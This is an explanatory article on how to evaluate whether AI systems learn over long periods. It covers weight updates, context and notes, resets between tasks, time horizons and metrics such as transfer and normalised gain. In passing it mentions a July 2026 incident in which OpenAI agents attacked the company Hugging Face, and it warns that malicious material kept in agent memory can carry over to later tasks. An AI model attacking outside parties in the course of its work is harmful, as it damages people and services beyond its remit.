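# Evaluating how AI systems learn and adapt over long periods

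## How an AI system can learn after its training ends

Evaluating how AI systems learn over long periods means measuring whether a system performs better because of what it has already done, over many tasks, many attempts at one task or many hours of work. Most AI tests do not measure this because they score each task separately and erase the system's record of it before the next one starts. A high score on such a test shows what the system can do at the start, but not whether it would do better on the hundredth task than on the first.

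### Training and fixed weights

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is made of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer from the news outlet Transformer, the weights start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network responds usefully to its input. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. They then adjust the weights further, for example with human ratings of the model's answers, or with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

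After release, the model's weights stay fixed, so a user who praises or corrects an answer doesn't change them. Developers do this partly for convenience, but also because user feedback could damage the model if it altered the weights. Hostile users could push the model into producing racist output, and even well-meant feedback could gradually weaken the effects of the original training.

A released model can still use new experience, which can be stored in three places: the text the model is working on, notes kept outside the model, and the model's weights.

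### Where later experience can go

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). It can hold instructions, worked examples and a record of the model's earlier steps, which often improve the model's performance without changing its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this "in-context learning" in 2020. By early 2026, according to Transformer, several companies offered windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, the largest of which could hold about 25 novels.

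Whatever a model learns in context disappears when the conversation ends. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. A long task can also fill the context window before the work is finished. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model replaces the long history with a summary and continues from there. Any detail the summary omits is no longer in the context.

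External notes last longer. A model cannot keep files on its own, so this depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it has and what it can store. The harness saves text to a file or database during one session and puts the relevant parts into the context in a later one. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay optimistic about this approach, points out that such notes work like compaction summaries, since both pass text from one stretch of work to the next. The essay also shows that notes can get in the way, with the example of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that kept bringing up a stored note where it was irrelevant. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, a 2026 essay on AI agents, reports that continual learning currently happens entirely in harnesses of this kind, which keep large stores of text files and insert them at the right moment, and says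 the results are often "janky".

The remaining option is to resume training and change the weights. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after a network learns a later one. Training on a new task changes the weights to reduce errors on that task, and, as *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, nothing in the procedure protects earlier tasks that depend on the same weights. Researchers have known since the 1980s that this is one side of a trade-off between plasticity (the capacity to learn something new) and stability (the capacity to retain what was already learned). Freezing a network's weights prevents forgetting, but it also stops the network from acquiring anything new.

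Developers can partly remedy this by mixing old training material in with the new. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares LoRA to sticking notes into a cookbook, which works for small changes but poorly for large ones, such as turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

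Many researchers are working on better methods, but the results so far are narrow. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that a Georgia Tech group had invented plausible events set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, typhoons and a World Cup, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. In the group's method, Synapse, one language model writes news articles and practice questions about these events, and another is trained on them. After this training, Google's open model Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions correctly, compared with 53.73% with an alternative method. But the updated models sometimes did worse on exact figures, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and searching an external database worked better for those. This is some evidence that notes and weights suit different kinds of knowledge.

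The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received a programming workspace, a set of graded answers to mathematics problems, and its own weights, which it could edit directly. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody outside the group had replicated the work by late November.

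DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* describes a proposal by Google researchers to link short-term and long-term storage. The model collects new information in temporary memory while in use. It then enters a "sleep" phase, in which it takes no input and transfers that information into newly added weights rather than overwriting the existing ones.

### Learning and ability

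Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier knowledge. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026) describes it as learning new tasks without erasing prior knowledge, an ability that animals have but that is hard to achieve in artificial networks.

Some writers use "learning" only for changes to the weights. A broader sense is more useful for testing, because tests measure performance, and performance can improve whether the experience is stored in the context, in a file or in the weights.

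An episode is one self-contained task, from the first instruction to the score. A reset erases everything the system has kept from earlier episodes before the next one begins. The harness empties the context, deletes any notes, and restores the original weights if they have changed. A system that is reset after every episode cannot show continual learning, however good it might be at it.

Ability and learning need to be measured separately. Suppose two systems work through the same ten equally hard tasks without being reset. System A scores 70 on every task, while System B scores 30 on the first and improves in even steps to 80 on the last. A has the higher average, 70 to B's 55, and is the better choice for somebody who has only these ten tasks. But only B learned, and it overtakes A on the ninth task. Somebody with a hundred such tasks would probably want B, provided that it keeps scoring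 as well as it did on the last task.

The example assumes that the later tasks were no easier than the earlier ones and that B's improvement was not luck. In a real test, evaluators have to show that both assumptions hold.

### How much continual learning matters

Researchers often list continual learning among the things current AI lacks, as the abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes. They disagree about how serious the lack is.

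Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called language models' inability to keep learning on the job a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. He compares the models with the video editors he hires, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He finds that language models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and he has no way to coach them to do better. At the time, his median estimate for when an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does was 2032.

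In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies spend money on teaching models individual skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if a system that learns like a human were close. The argument is weaker than it looks, since a company may well pay for skills it can sell now while it works on a general learner.

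In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel argues that reinforcement learning works best where a model can attempt the same task thousands of times in identical copies of an environment. Nobody can rerun an election or a court case that way, so a model has to learn such fields from a small amount of real experience. Patel adds that whatever a model works out during one job is wasted unless its weights are updated to include it.

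His view had not softened by August 2026, when he compared today's note-keeping agents to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Each student tries to play, writes notes for the next and leaves. He argues that however many students take part, no set of notes will let the last one play well at the first attempt. The analogy fits skills that are hard to put into words. It is less convincing when the useful lesson is a fact that fits in a sentence, such as which of two company databases is out of date, and a good deal of office work depends on such facts.

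Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in the summer of 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that December that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. Neither named a method in those remarks, and Transformer reported that some observers wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something the rest of the field did not.

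In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that the very capable AI systems he expects might not require continual learning. He argued that pre-training and reinforcement learning already give models broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning does much of what learning on the job does for people, though somewhat more weakly and for a shorter time. A million tokens, he said, would take him days or weeks to read. He thought these methods would get most of the way to such systems even if they were not enough on their own. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or others would solve continual learning within one or two years.

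Amodei's main evidence was programming. He said users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seldom complain that it lacks a year's familiarity with their company's code, because the model reads the code into its context. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code is itself a written record of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei took this as a concession, because if reading the record is enough, then reading it into context replaced months on the job. Each has a point, but programming can't settle the disagreement because it has the most complete written record of any kind of work. A better test would use tasks whose useful regularities nobody has written down, so that a system has to discover them by doing the work.

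Others are more confident than Amodei that context will suffice. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a 2026 post that collects forecasts, quotes several of them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects stored skills and context to be "plenty good enough" because a better model arrives every few months, so anyone who trains experience into the current model's weights must either start again or stay a model behind. Dean Ball, who also writes about AI, changed his mind after using Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a new project, it searched his earlier ones and flagged a data-processing problem from two months before. This is one user's account, but it describes just the sort of lesson an employee carries from job to job.

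How much a system can learn this way depends on the length of its context, and accounts of the trend differ. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that context lengths grow 30-fold a year and describes very long contexts as a possible route to continual learning, with speed and cost as the obstacles. Patel told Amodei that lengths had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years, and that users notice models getting worse as the context fills. Transformer's figures fit Patel's account better. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, already accepted about 2 million tokens, as many as the longest windows the article reports for early 2026. If a million tokens is a week's reading, six months on the job would come to about 26 million. Amodei regards the gap as an engineering problem that requires training on longer contexts and finding the memory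 to serve them.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that a model cannot learn enough in advance. Their "big world hypothesis", summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that the world is so much more complex than any system in it that every model of the world is an approximation and needs constant revision. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

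Events in 2026 have not decided the dispute. There is little to support Douglas's forecast if learning has to happen in the weights. *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, still describes agents that struggle to absorb new knowledge from their users. But agents have improved steadily if notes and context also count as learning. The survey of safety researchers in *Perspectives on continual learning* found opinion similarly divided, though it was small and the post describes it as low-effort. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years, while four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most paid work would be a continual-learning agent. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were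 70 percentage points apart.

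## Why most evaluations reset the system after every task

Standard tests of AI systems provide little evidence of how much continual learning matters, because they reset the system after every episode. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) compares this to restarting your life every time you do something. Evaluators still do this because resets make tests faster, cheaper and easier to interpret, and most of those advantages are lost when a system is allowed to remember earlier episodes.

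### Practical advantages

Resets keep the statistics simple. Suppose a model solves half of 500 tasks, and no result influences another. The standard error of its score is then the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 500, or about 2.2 percentage points, so its real success rate on tasks of this kind probably lies within 4 or 5 points of the measured one. Without resets, this formula no longer holds. A system that draws a wrong conclusion from the third task may apply it to the next hundred, and those results would then partly reflect that one mistake.

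Some dependence between tasks remains even with resets, because test authors tend to write similar tasks in groups. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), for example, puts crossword puzzles of several sizes into one group. It gives each task in a group of n a weight of 1/√n, so four similar tasks count as two. Each model made about eight attempts at each task, and the researchers estimated the error by randomly resampling groups, tasks and attempts 10,000 times. Computer faults spoiled a few attempts but did not affect the others. In a task stream (a series of tasks given to the same system in order, without resets), a crash at task 200 could affect every later task.

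Resetting the system after every task also lets evaluators run tasks in parallel. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) instead gave an agent, a model that acts step by step through software tools, a memory that lasted from task to task. The agent had to work through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public code repositories, one task at a time. At up to 20 minutes per task, a single run could last almost seven days, not counting the time to check the agent's code. With resets and 500 machines, the same work would take at most 20 minutes.

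The researchers also had to choose an order for the tasks. They arranged the tasks within each repository by date, then merged the 12 series, trying to put tasks with useful lessons before related tasks in other repositories. They managed this for 55 of the 66 pairs they had identified. They ran each configuration through the merged series four times, always in the same order, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much the order mattered. An evaluator who resets the system after every task can ignore the order.

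Resets let evaluators repeat a task exactly. Each SWE-bench task comes with its own Docker image, a frozen copy of the software and files it needs, so every model starts from the same state. A model may still act differently each time because it chooses its words partly at random, but several attempts will show how much that matters. In a task stream, a system's actions change the conditions of its later tasks. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) gave pairs of streams the same starting state, tasks, tools and budgets, but left each agent's changes to its environment in place for the next task. By the twentieth task, two agents could be working with different files, and an agent that had damaged its files early on would have a harder test.

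Resetting the system also reduces the human work needed for comparisons. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. Because each task starts the same way every time, evaluators can reuse those timings for every later model. To get a comparable figure for a stream of tasks, one person would have to work through the whole stream in order, and that person couldn't repeat it as a newcomer.

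Finally, resets make it possible to compare models that have no memory. The models in that study date from 2019 to 2025, and none of them could retain anything between tasks by itself. The oldest model, GPT-2, had a context window too short for the harness used on the longer tasks, so the researchers entered a zero for it there. If the score had depended on memory, they would largely have been comparing the software around the models, and it would have been hard to put six years of results on one scale.

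### Resets in training

Developers also build resettable tasks because reinforcement learning depends on them. Many copies of a model attempt the same task from the same starting state. Because only their actions differ, any difference in outcome must come from those actions, and training can strengthen the ones that worked. If each copy started from a different state, a good result might be due to an easy start.

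In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, Patel calls a field "grindable" if it allows this kind of mass repetition. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each have a copy of the same repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots shopping at the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of applications like Slack or Gmail instead, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour. He thinks this is one reason models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary applications than at writing code. He also lists other causes, including a shortage of visual training data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

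Training tasks and test tasks both need a fixed starting state, an instruction and an automatic score. Models therefore mostly practice the kind of work that reset-based tests measure. Patel suspects that these skills do not fully carry over to longer work. His evidence is thin because it rests on a remark by Amodei that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it.

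Robotics provides better evidence, partly because resetting a robot's environment takes more work. A program can restore a folder of files in seconds, but somebody has to put a robot's blocks back on the table. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Persistent Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* that the successes of reinforcement learning depend on a reset mechanism that researchers seldom emphasise. Outside simulation, resetting requires special equipment or constant human supervision.

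*CRONOS* (2026) compared robot-control models trained in conventional episodes, with a reset after each one, with the same models trained without those resets. Each robot was tested on four tasks in a row. On the first task, success rates were about the same after both kinds of training. On the second, in sequences that had appeared in training, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time after non-episodic training and 26% after episodic training. For another model, SpatialVLA, the figures were 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, OpenVLA's success rate was roughly twice as high with non-episodic training as with episodic training, and SpatialVLA's was roughly three times as high. Unfamiliar sequences followed the same trend. Evaluators who reset the scene after every task would have judged the two methods equally good. The difference probably reflects how well the models cope with the state the previous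 task left behind, which is a separate skill from learning.

### Long tasks and learned context

An agent can work on one task for hours without the evaluator finding out whether it learns. The best-known measure built on long tasks is the time horizon of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the research organisation where most of Kwa's group worked. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that this does not mean the agent can work unattended for two hours.

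Kwa and colleagues calculated it from 170 tasks, which took people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. For each task they took t, the typical time of the people who succeeded. They then fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each model, the fit finds β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, which σ turns into a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, which for o3 would mean roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

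Learning plays only a small part in this. An agent can learn within an attempt, and Kwa's group attributes some of the growth in horizons to models adapting better to their own mistakes. In a sample of 31 failures by GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. But the evaluation is designed so that the agent keeps none of this learning for its next attempt. Its eighth attempt at a task therefore gains nothing from the first seven, whereas a person would be much quicker by then. Two agents could have the same horizon even if one would improve greatly with practice and the other not at all.

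The tasks also give systems little opportunity to use accumulated knowledge. Kwa and colleagues chose self-contained tasks that need much less context than a typical task in the middle of a project. They use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, someone who maintains a piece of software knows its past faults, where things are in the code, and whether the organisation prefers quick or thorough repairs.

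A small experiment in the same paper shows how much such knowledge can help. The researchers took five recent issues (faults to repair or changes to make) from one of METR's repositories and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and asked outside contractors to do the same work. Maintainers then scored each solution 1.0 if they could accept it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 if it needed changes first. Times are available for both groups on four of the tasks.

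| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Mark for contractor's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| 9, second part (slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 |

According to the paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers. Across the four jobs, maintainers needed 35 minutes in total and contractors needed 356, about ten times as long. The ratio was lowest on the job with the worst contractor solution, and finishing that job properly would probably have taken a contractor longer.

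Four issues from one repository can't establish a general ratio, and knowledge of the repository doesn't explain all of the difference. Some contractors didn't know the project's tools, or had to remind themselves what a statistical method was. Contractors also spend time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which took between a quarter and three-quarters of their time on other tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. That is about 11 minutes at most, far too little to explain the 88-minute gap on issue 11. Most of that gap probably comes from context the maintainers had built up by working on the code, though the experiment can't separate this from their familiarity with the tools.

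The AI agents' success rates were lower than the maintainers' times would predict but fitted the contractors' times reasonably well. The three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) failed all 30 attempts at issue 11, which only required simple comments in ten files. They knew the tools better than the contractors did but had more trouble with the wider context of the code. These models are old now, and current ones might well manage issue 11, but evaluators still have to decide whose time to count. Issue 11 takes five minutes or 93 minutes depending on whom they time, and METR's horizons are mostly based on people who are new to the work. An agent with an eight-hour horizon is therefore comparable to a capable contractor on the first day, and it starts every attempt equally new to the work.

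Kwa's group suggests that an AI with a horizon of one month, about 167 working hours, could acquire context as a new employee does, because new employees start to be useful after roughly a month. That may be right, but they infer it from the length of the task. Showing that a system had reached that horizon would not measure how much it learned in the first week or whether those lessons helped in its next job.

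METR has since enlarged the set of tasks but kept the same principle. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's public data, describes 228 software tasks and a horizon that is still estimated from repeated attempts at each. Current measurements also stop well short of a month. *The Customer Is the Builder* projects the trend to a working month and a working year, following METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, and calls the resulting dates extrapolations.

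### Sessions without a reset

Romain Froger and co-authors tested what happens when the system is not reset between tasks. Their paper, *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*, was under review in December 2026 for the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, they turned two established benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Gaia2, into sequences of tasks. SWE-Bench Pro tests programming. Gaia2, which Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Gaia2*, uses environments that change whether or not the agent acts. In the new versions, the conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions all carried over from one task to the next.

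Agents that did well on the ordinary versions became noticeably less reliable as this material accumulated. Voss gives no figure for the drop, so it is unclear whether it would matter much in practice. As a remedy, Froger's group proposes training on sequences as well, so that a model's earlier actions limit its later ones during training. They report that this made agents more reliable, including on kinds of task absent from the training.

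Both benchmarks consist of tasks written to stand alone, which limits what the result shows. Asawa uses competition mathematics problems to make the general point that putting tasks in order does not mean solving one will help with the next. Agents in such a sequence face the drawbacks of a long history and may gain little from it. Froger's finding is therefore good evidence that a score from reset tasks can overstate how reliable an agent will be in a long session, but weaker evidence that agents can't learn from experience.

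*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) reports a similar drop where the tasks do depend on each other. The benchmark has 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications, and the later stages of each project use decisions, figures and files from the earlier ones. The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one, and no system finished a whole project. When some of the subtasks were given as separate tests with identical scoring, agents did substantially better on them. If an agent miscalculates a budget in the first stage, the error will spoil the later stages that rely on that budget, however competent the agent is at each.

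Carrying experience forward can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested agents on research tasks, with and without resets between tasks, and found that the agents without resets did better when time or computing power was limited. With larger budgets, the reset agents partly caught up because they could work out during a task what the others already knew. But some agents that kept their experience applied an earlier lesson to tasks where it was false, and searched only among options that fit it.

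Whether a reset helps or hurts should then depend on the quality of what it removes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) examined this with long data-analysis tasks, in which agents tended to explore and check less as they went on and to rely more on what they had already built. The researchers reset the working environment once, partway through, and compared accuracy on the remaining steps with and without the reset. The reset helped where accuracy without it was below 30% and hurt where that accuracy was above 70%. This is plausible, but chance could produce some of the same pattern. An agent that does badly on a task partly through bad luck will usually do better on a second try even without a reset, and one that does very well partly through good luck will tend to do worse.

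### The case for keeping resets

The best argument for resets, which these experiments illustrate, is that without them a single score combines the help and harm from earlier tasks. Suppose a company updates its model and the score on a reset-based test rises from 60 to 66. If the tasks and the harness are the same and the rise is larger than the margin of error, the model has become better at such tasks. On a task stream, the same six points might come from a stronger start, better notes, or a lucky early discovery that made all the later tasks easier. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* acknowledges this difficulty and recommends examining how agents work, because final performance cannot show whether an agent lacked good ideas or had one and discarded it. Resets also confine the damage from misleading or malicious material to one episode. The paper warns that such material could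 influence many later tasks if the agent keeps it.

The fresh-start score is the right measure for some purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot an unrelated question each day, in a new conversation, wants to know how well it answers with no history. But that score isn't enough for someone who plans to keep an agent on the same code for a year, and the contractors' times suggest how much it leaves out.

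Tests of learning also need resets. *PAST-Bench* (2026) uses a partial one. It gives an agent a series of episodes that share something useful, such as an unstated rule, and clears the context after each episode but keeps the agent's stored notes and files. If a later episode goes better because of an earlier one, the lesson must have come through those notes and files. If the earlier conversation had stayed in the context, the agent might only have been rereading it, which would still be learning in the broad sense but would end with the conversation.

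*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* uses a reset as a control. One agent keeps its saved experience from task to task, while a second agent, built on the same model, does the same tasks but loses its saved experience after each one. If the first agent scores 80 on the twentieth task, we can't conclude from that score alone that it learned anything, because the second might score 80 too.

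## Measuring learning separately from ability

Measuring learning requires comparing two scores, since a single score can't show whether experience helped. Researchers have compared different pairs of scores, and the choice of pair determines whether the result measures forgetting, help from earlier tasks, or learning speed.

### Scores before and after each task

Several common measures come from work on neural networks that learn one task after another by changing their weights. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tests a network on every task each time it finishes learning one. The scores form a table, R, where R(i, j) is the score on task j after the network has learned task i. The test examples are separate from the training examples, so a network can't score well just by memorising answers.

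An invented example with three tasks, scored out of 100, might look like this:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After learning task 1 | 80 | 25 | 15 |
| After learning task 2 | 60 | 85 | 20 |
| After learning task 3 | 50 | 75 | 90 |

The average score is the mean of the last row, (50 + 75 + 90) / 3, or 71.7. It measures what the network can do at the end, but not how much of that it learned during training. A network with random starting weights can do almost nothing before training, so nearly all of its final ability is learned. The distinction matters a lot for a language model that may already be able to do the tasks.

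Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For each task except the last, we take the final score and subtract the score right after the network learned that task:

backward transfer = [(50 − 80) + (75 − 85)] / 2 = −20

A negative result means forgetting, here an average of 20 points per task, and a positive result means that learning later tasks improved performance on earlier ones. Some researchers reverse the sign and call the result forgetting. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, also includes the last task in the average, though the network has had no time to forget it. Its formula would give (30 + 10 + 0) / 3, or 13.3, for the same table.

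Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a task the network has not reached yet. For each task except the first, we take the score just before the network starts learning it and subtract the score before any training:

forward transfer = [(25 − 10) + (20 − 10)] / 2 = 12.5

Backward transfer is easy to misread because a system that has learned little has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. An ordinary network that saw the training examples once had an average accuracy of 0.53 and backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes through the examples, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. These figures imply that accuracy right after learning a task rose from about 0.61 to 0.81, so the network given five passes forgot more partly because it had learned more.

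The same experiment included a system with a separate small network for each task. Later training did not change the earlier networks, so backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy after one pass was only 0.56. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which stores some old examples and adjusts any weight change that would increase the errors on them, reached an average accuracy of 0.86 with slightly positive backward transfer. They recommend using the two transfer figures to choose between systems with similar average scores.

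Researchers now apply these measures to language-model agents that keep notes. *LifeMem* (2026) compares an agent's score on a task after the whole stream with its score just after learning that task. Forgetting has a different cause in these agents, which may retrieve a newer, less suitable note even though the original is still in the file. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tested eight agents built on one model and found that a lesson that helped immediately did not always keep helping, because later experience could change its effect. The agent may also write notes about the retest itself, so the evaluator has to run it on a copy of the notes and discard the copy afterwards.

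### Forgetting between checks

Backward transfer uses each task's score at only two moments, so it does not capture changes between them. If the score on task 1 in the example had fallen to 20 instead of 60 after task 2, then recovered to 50, backward transfer would still be −20. *ACCRUE* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also averages the losses over every later stage. By that measure, forgetting would rise from 17.5 to 27.5.

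Even this misses a drop in accuracy that begins and ends within one stage. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) looked for such drops by testing networks after every weight update. When a network started a new task, its accuracy on old ones fell sharply and then partly recovered. This "stability gap" appeared with several standard methods for preventing forgetting, including replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new training.

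In one test of replay, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of image in 20 tasks. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. The researchers also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any time after the network had learned it, and these low points averaged 0.5%. The final average includes the newest task, on which the network did best, but leaving that task out would lower the average by only about two points. An unlucky choice of test images can't explain the difference either, since each check used 1,000 images per task.

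Testing this often takes a lot of computation, but it may not be necessary. The average low point was 3.6% with a check every 1,000 updates, which would still have revealed most of the problem. De Lange and colleagues also found that the gap grew as successive tasks became less alike. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) divides the largest drop by the accuracy before the new task began, so falls from 80% to 40% and from 40% to 20% both count as 50%. This lets researchers compare systems that started from different levels.

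These measures show how bad performance gets while a system is adapting, which matters if people are relying on the system at the time. The image networks changed their weights, so the size of their drops is weak evidence about agents that learn through notes. But an evaluator who tests any system only at the end of each task could miss a temporary failure.

### Gain over a fresh start

For a language model with considerable ability at the outset, the more useful comparison is usually with the same model on the same tasks without its earlier experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system through a stream of related tasks, then run it on the same tasks with a reset before each one. The second run is a fresh-start run. The gain on a task is the difference:

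gain = score with experience − fresh-start score

A task that is unusually hard for a system lowers both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect. A rise in scores during the stream is less reliable evidence of learning, because the later tasks may have been easier.

The benchmark's six domains have different scoring scales. One pays out poker winnings, for example, while another measures the error in a sales forecast. To average them, the researchers divide the gain by the headroom, the distance between the fresh-start score and the best possible score:

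normalised gain = (score with experience − fresh-start score) / (maximum score − fresh-start score)

Suppose the maximum score is 1. A system that scores 0.70 from a fresh start and 0.72 with experience has a normalised gain of 0.02 / 0.30, or 6.7%. A second system that improves from 0.30 to 0.50 has a normalised gain of 0.20 / 0.70, or 28.6%. The second system learned more, although the first is still much better at the tasks.

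The researchers therefore report a second figure, normalised reward, which measures every system against the fresh-start score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If that score were 0.40, the system that finished at 0.72 would have a normalised reward of 0.32 / 0.60, or 53%, and the one that finished at 0.50 would have 17%. This figure would matter more to a buyer, and the gain would matter more to a researcher comparing ways of storing experience.

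An evaluator can also measure gain on a single later test. In *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent questions a partner to solve a mystery, either after six earlier mysteries or with no earlier ones. The difference between its scores in these two conditions is its endpoint gain. The model with the highest final score was not the one that gained the most. The hints given in the six earlier mysteries shrank step by step, and the last of the six had none. *AHABENCH* defines the withdrawal gap as the average gain on the hinted mysteries minus the endpoint gain. A large gap means that much of the apparent progress depended on the hints.

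### The origin of normalised gain

Asawa and colleagues trace the formula to physics teaching. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected test results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The students answered questions about basic mechanics before and after the course. Hake divided each course's average improvement by the largest improvement possible:

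normalised gain = (final average − initial average) / (100 − initial average)

He used normalised gain because the other obvious measures depended on where the students started. Across the courses, initial score had a correlation of −0.49 with raw improvement, since classes that began with high scores had less room to improve, and +0.55 with final score. Its correlation with normalised gain was +0.02. Normalised gain averaged 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in courses with more discussion and hands-on work.

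Hake compared students with themselves several months earlier, so anything else they learned in that time also counted towards the gain. Continual Learning Bench avoids this problem by comparing against a fresh-start run, which uses the same system on the same tasks and differs only in the experience available.

Physics teachers still disagree about whether dividing by headroom is fair. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) used scores from 4,551 students in 89 courses to compare this method with Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. It concluded that dividing by headroom favours groups with high initial scores. Marx and Cummings, whose work the paper discusses, had found the opposite bias when researchers average each student's gain. *Content Sequencing and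 its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a reply by Coletta and colleagues, who argue that the apparent bias may come from leaving out scientific reasoning ability. Students who reason well could both start higher and learn more.

The same problem arises with AI systems. If stronger models have larger normalised gains, the formula may favour them, or they may be better learners. We can't use Hake's near-zero correlation to decide between these explanations, because a fair measure should show a correlation if ability helps with learning. It is safer to publish the fresh-start score and the score with experience alongside the normalised gain, so readers can see which scores produced the percentage.

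### When gain misleads

Dividing by headroom magnifies small errors when a system already does well. Suppose that chance moves the measured gain by 0.02. This changes the normalised gain by about 3 percentage points for a system with a fresh-start score of 0.30, and by 40 points for one with a score of 0.95. If the fresh-start score is 1, the formula divides by zero. Asawa and colleagues introduced the division so that tasks with little headroom would still count, but noise makes up more of a task's contribution as its headroom shrinks.

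Losses near the ceiling are an even bigger problem. A system that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 has a normalised gain of −200%, while no improvement can exceed 100%. One such result could cancel out good results on several other tasks. For student scores, Marx and Cummings divided a loss by the starting score instead, which would make this one about −11%. The simplest precaution for an AI benchmark is to choose tasks with plenty of room for improvement, which Asawa and colleagues also require.

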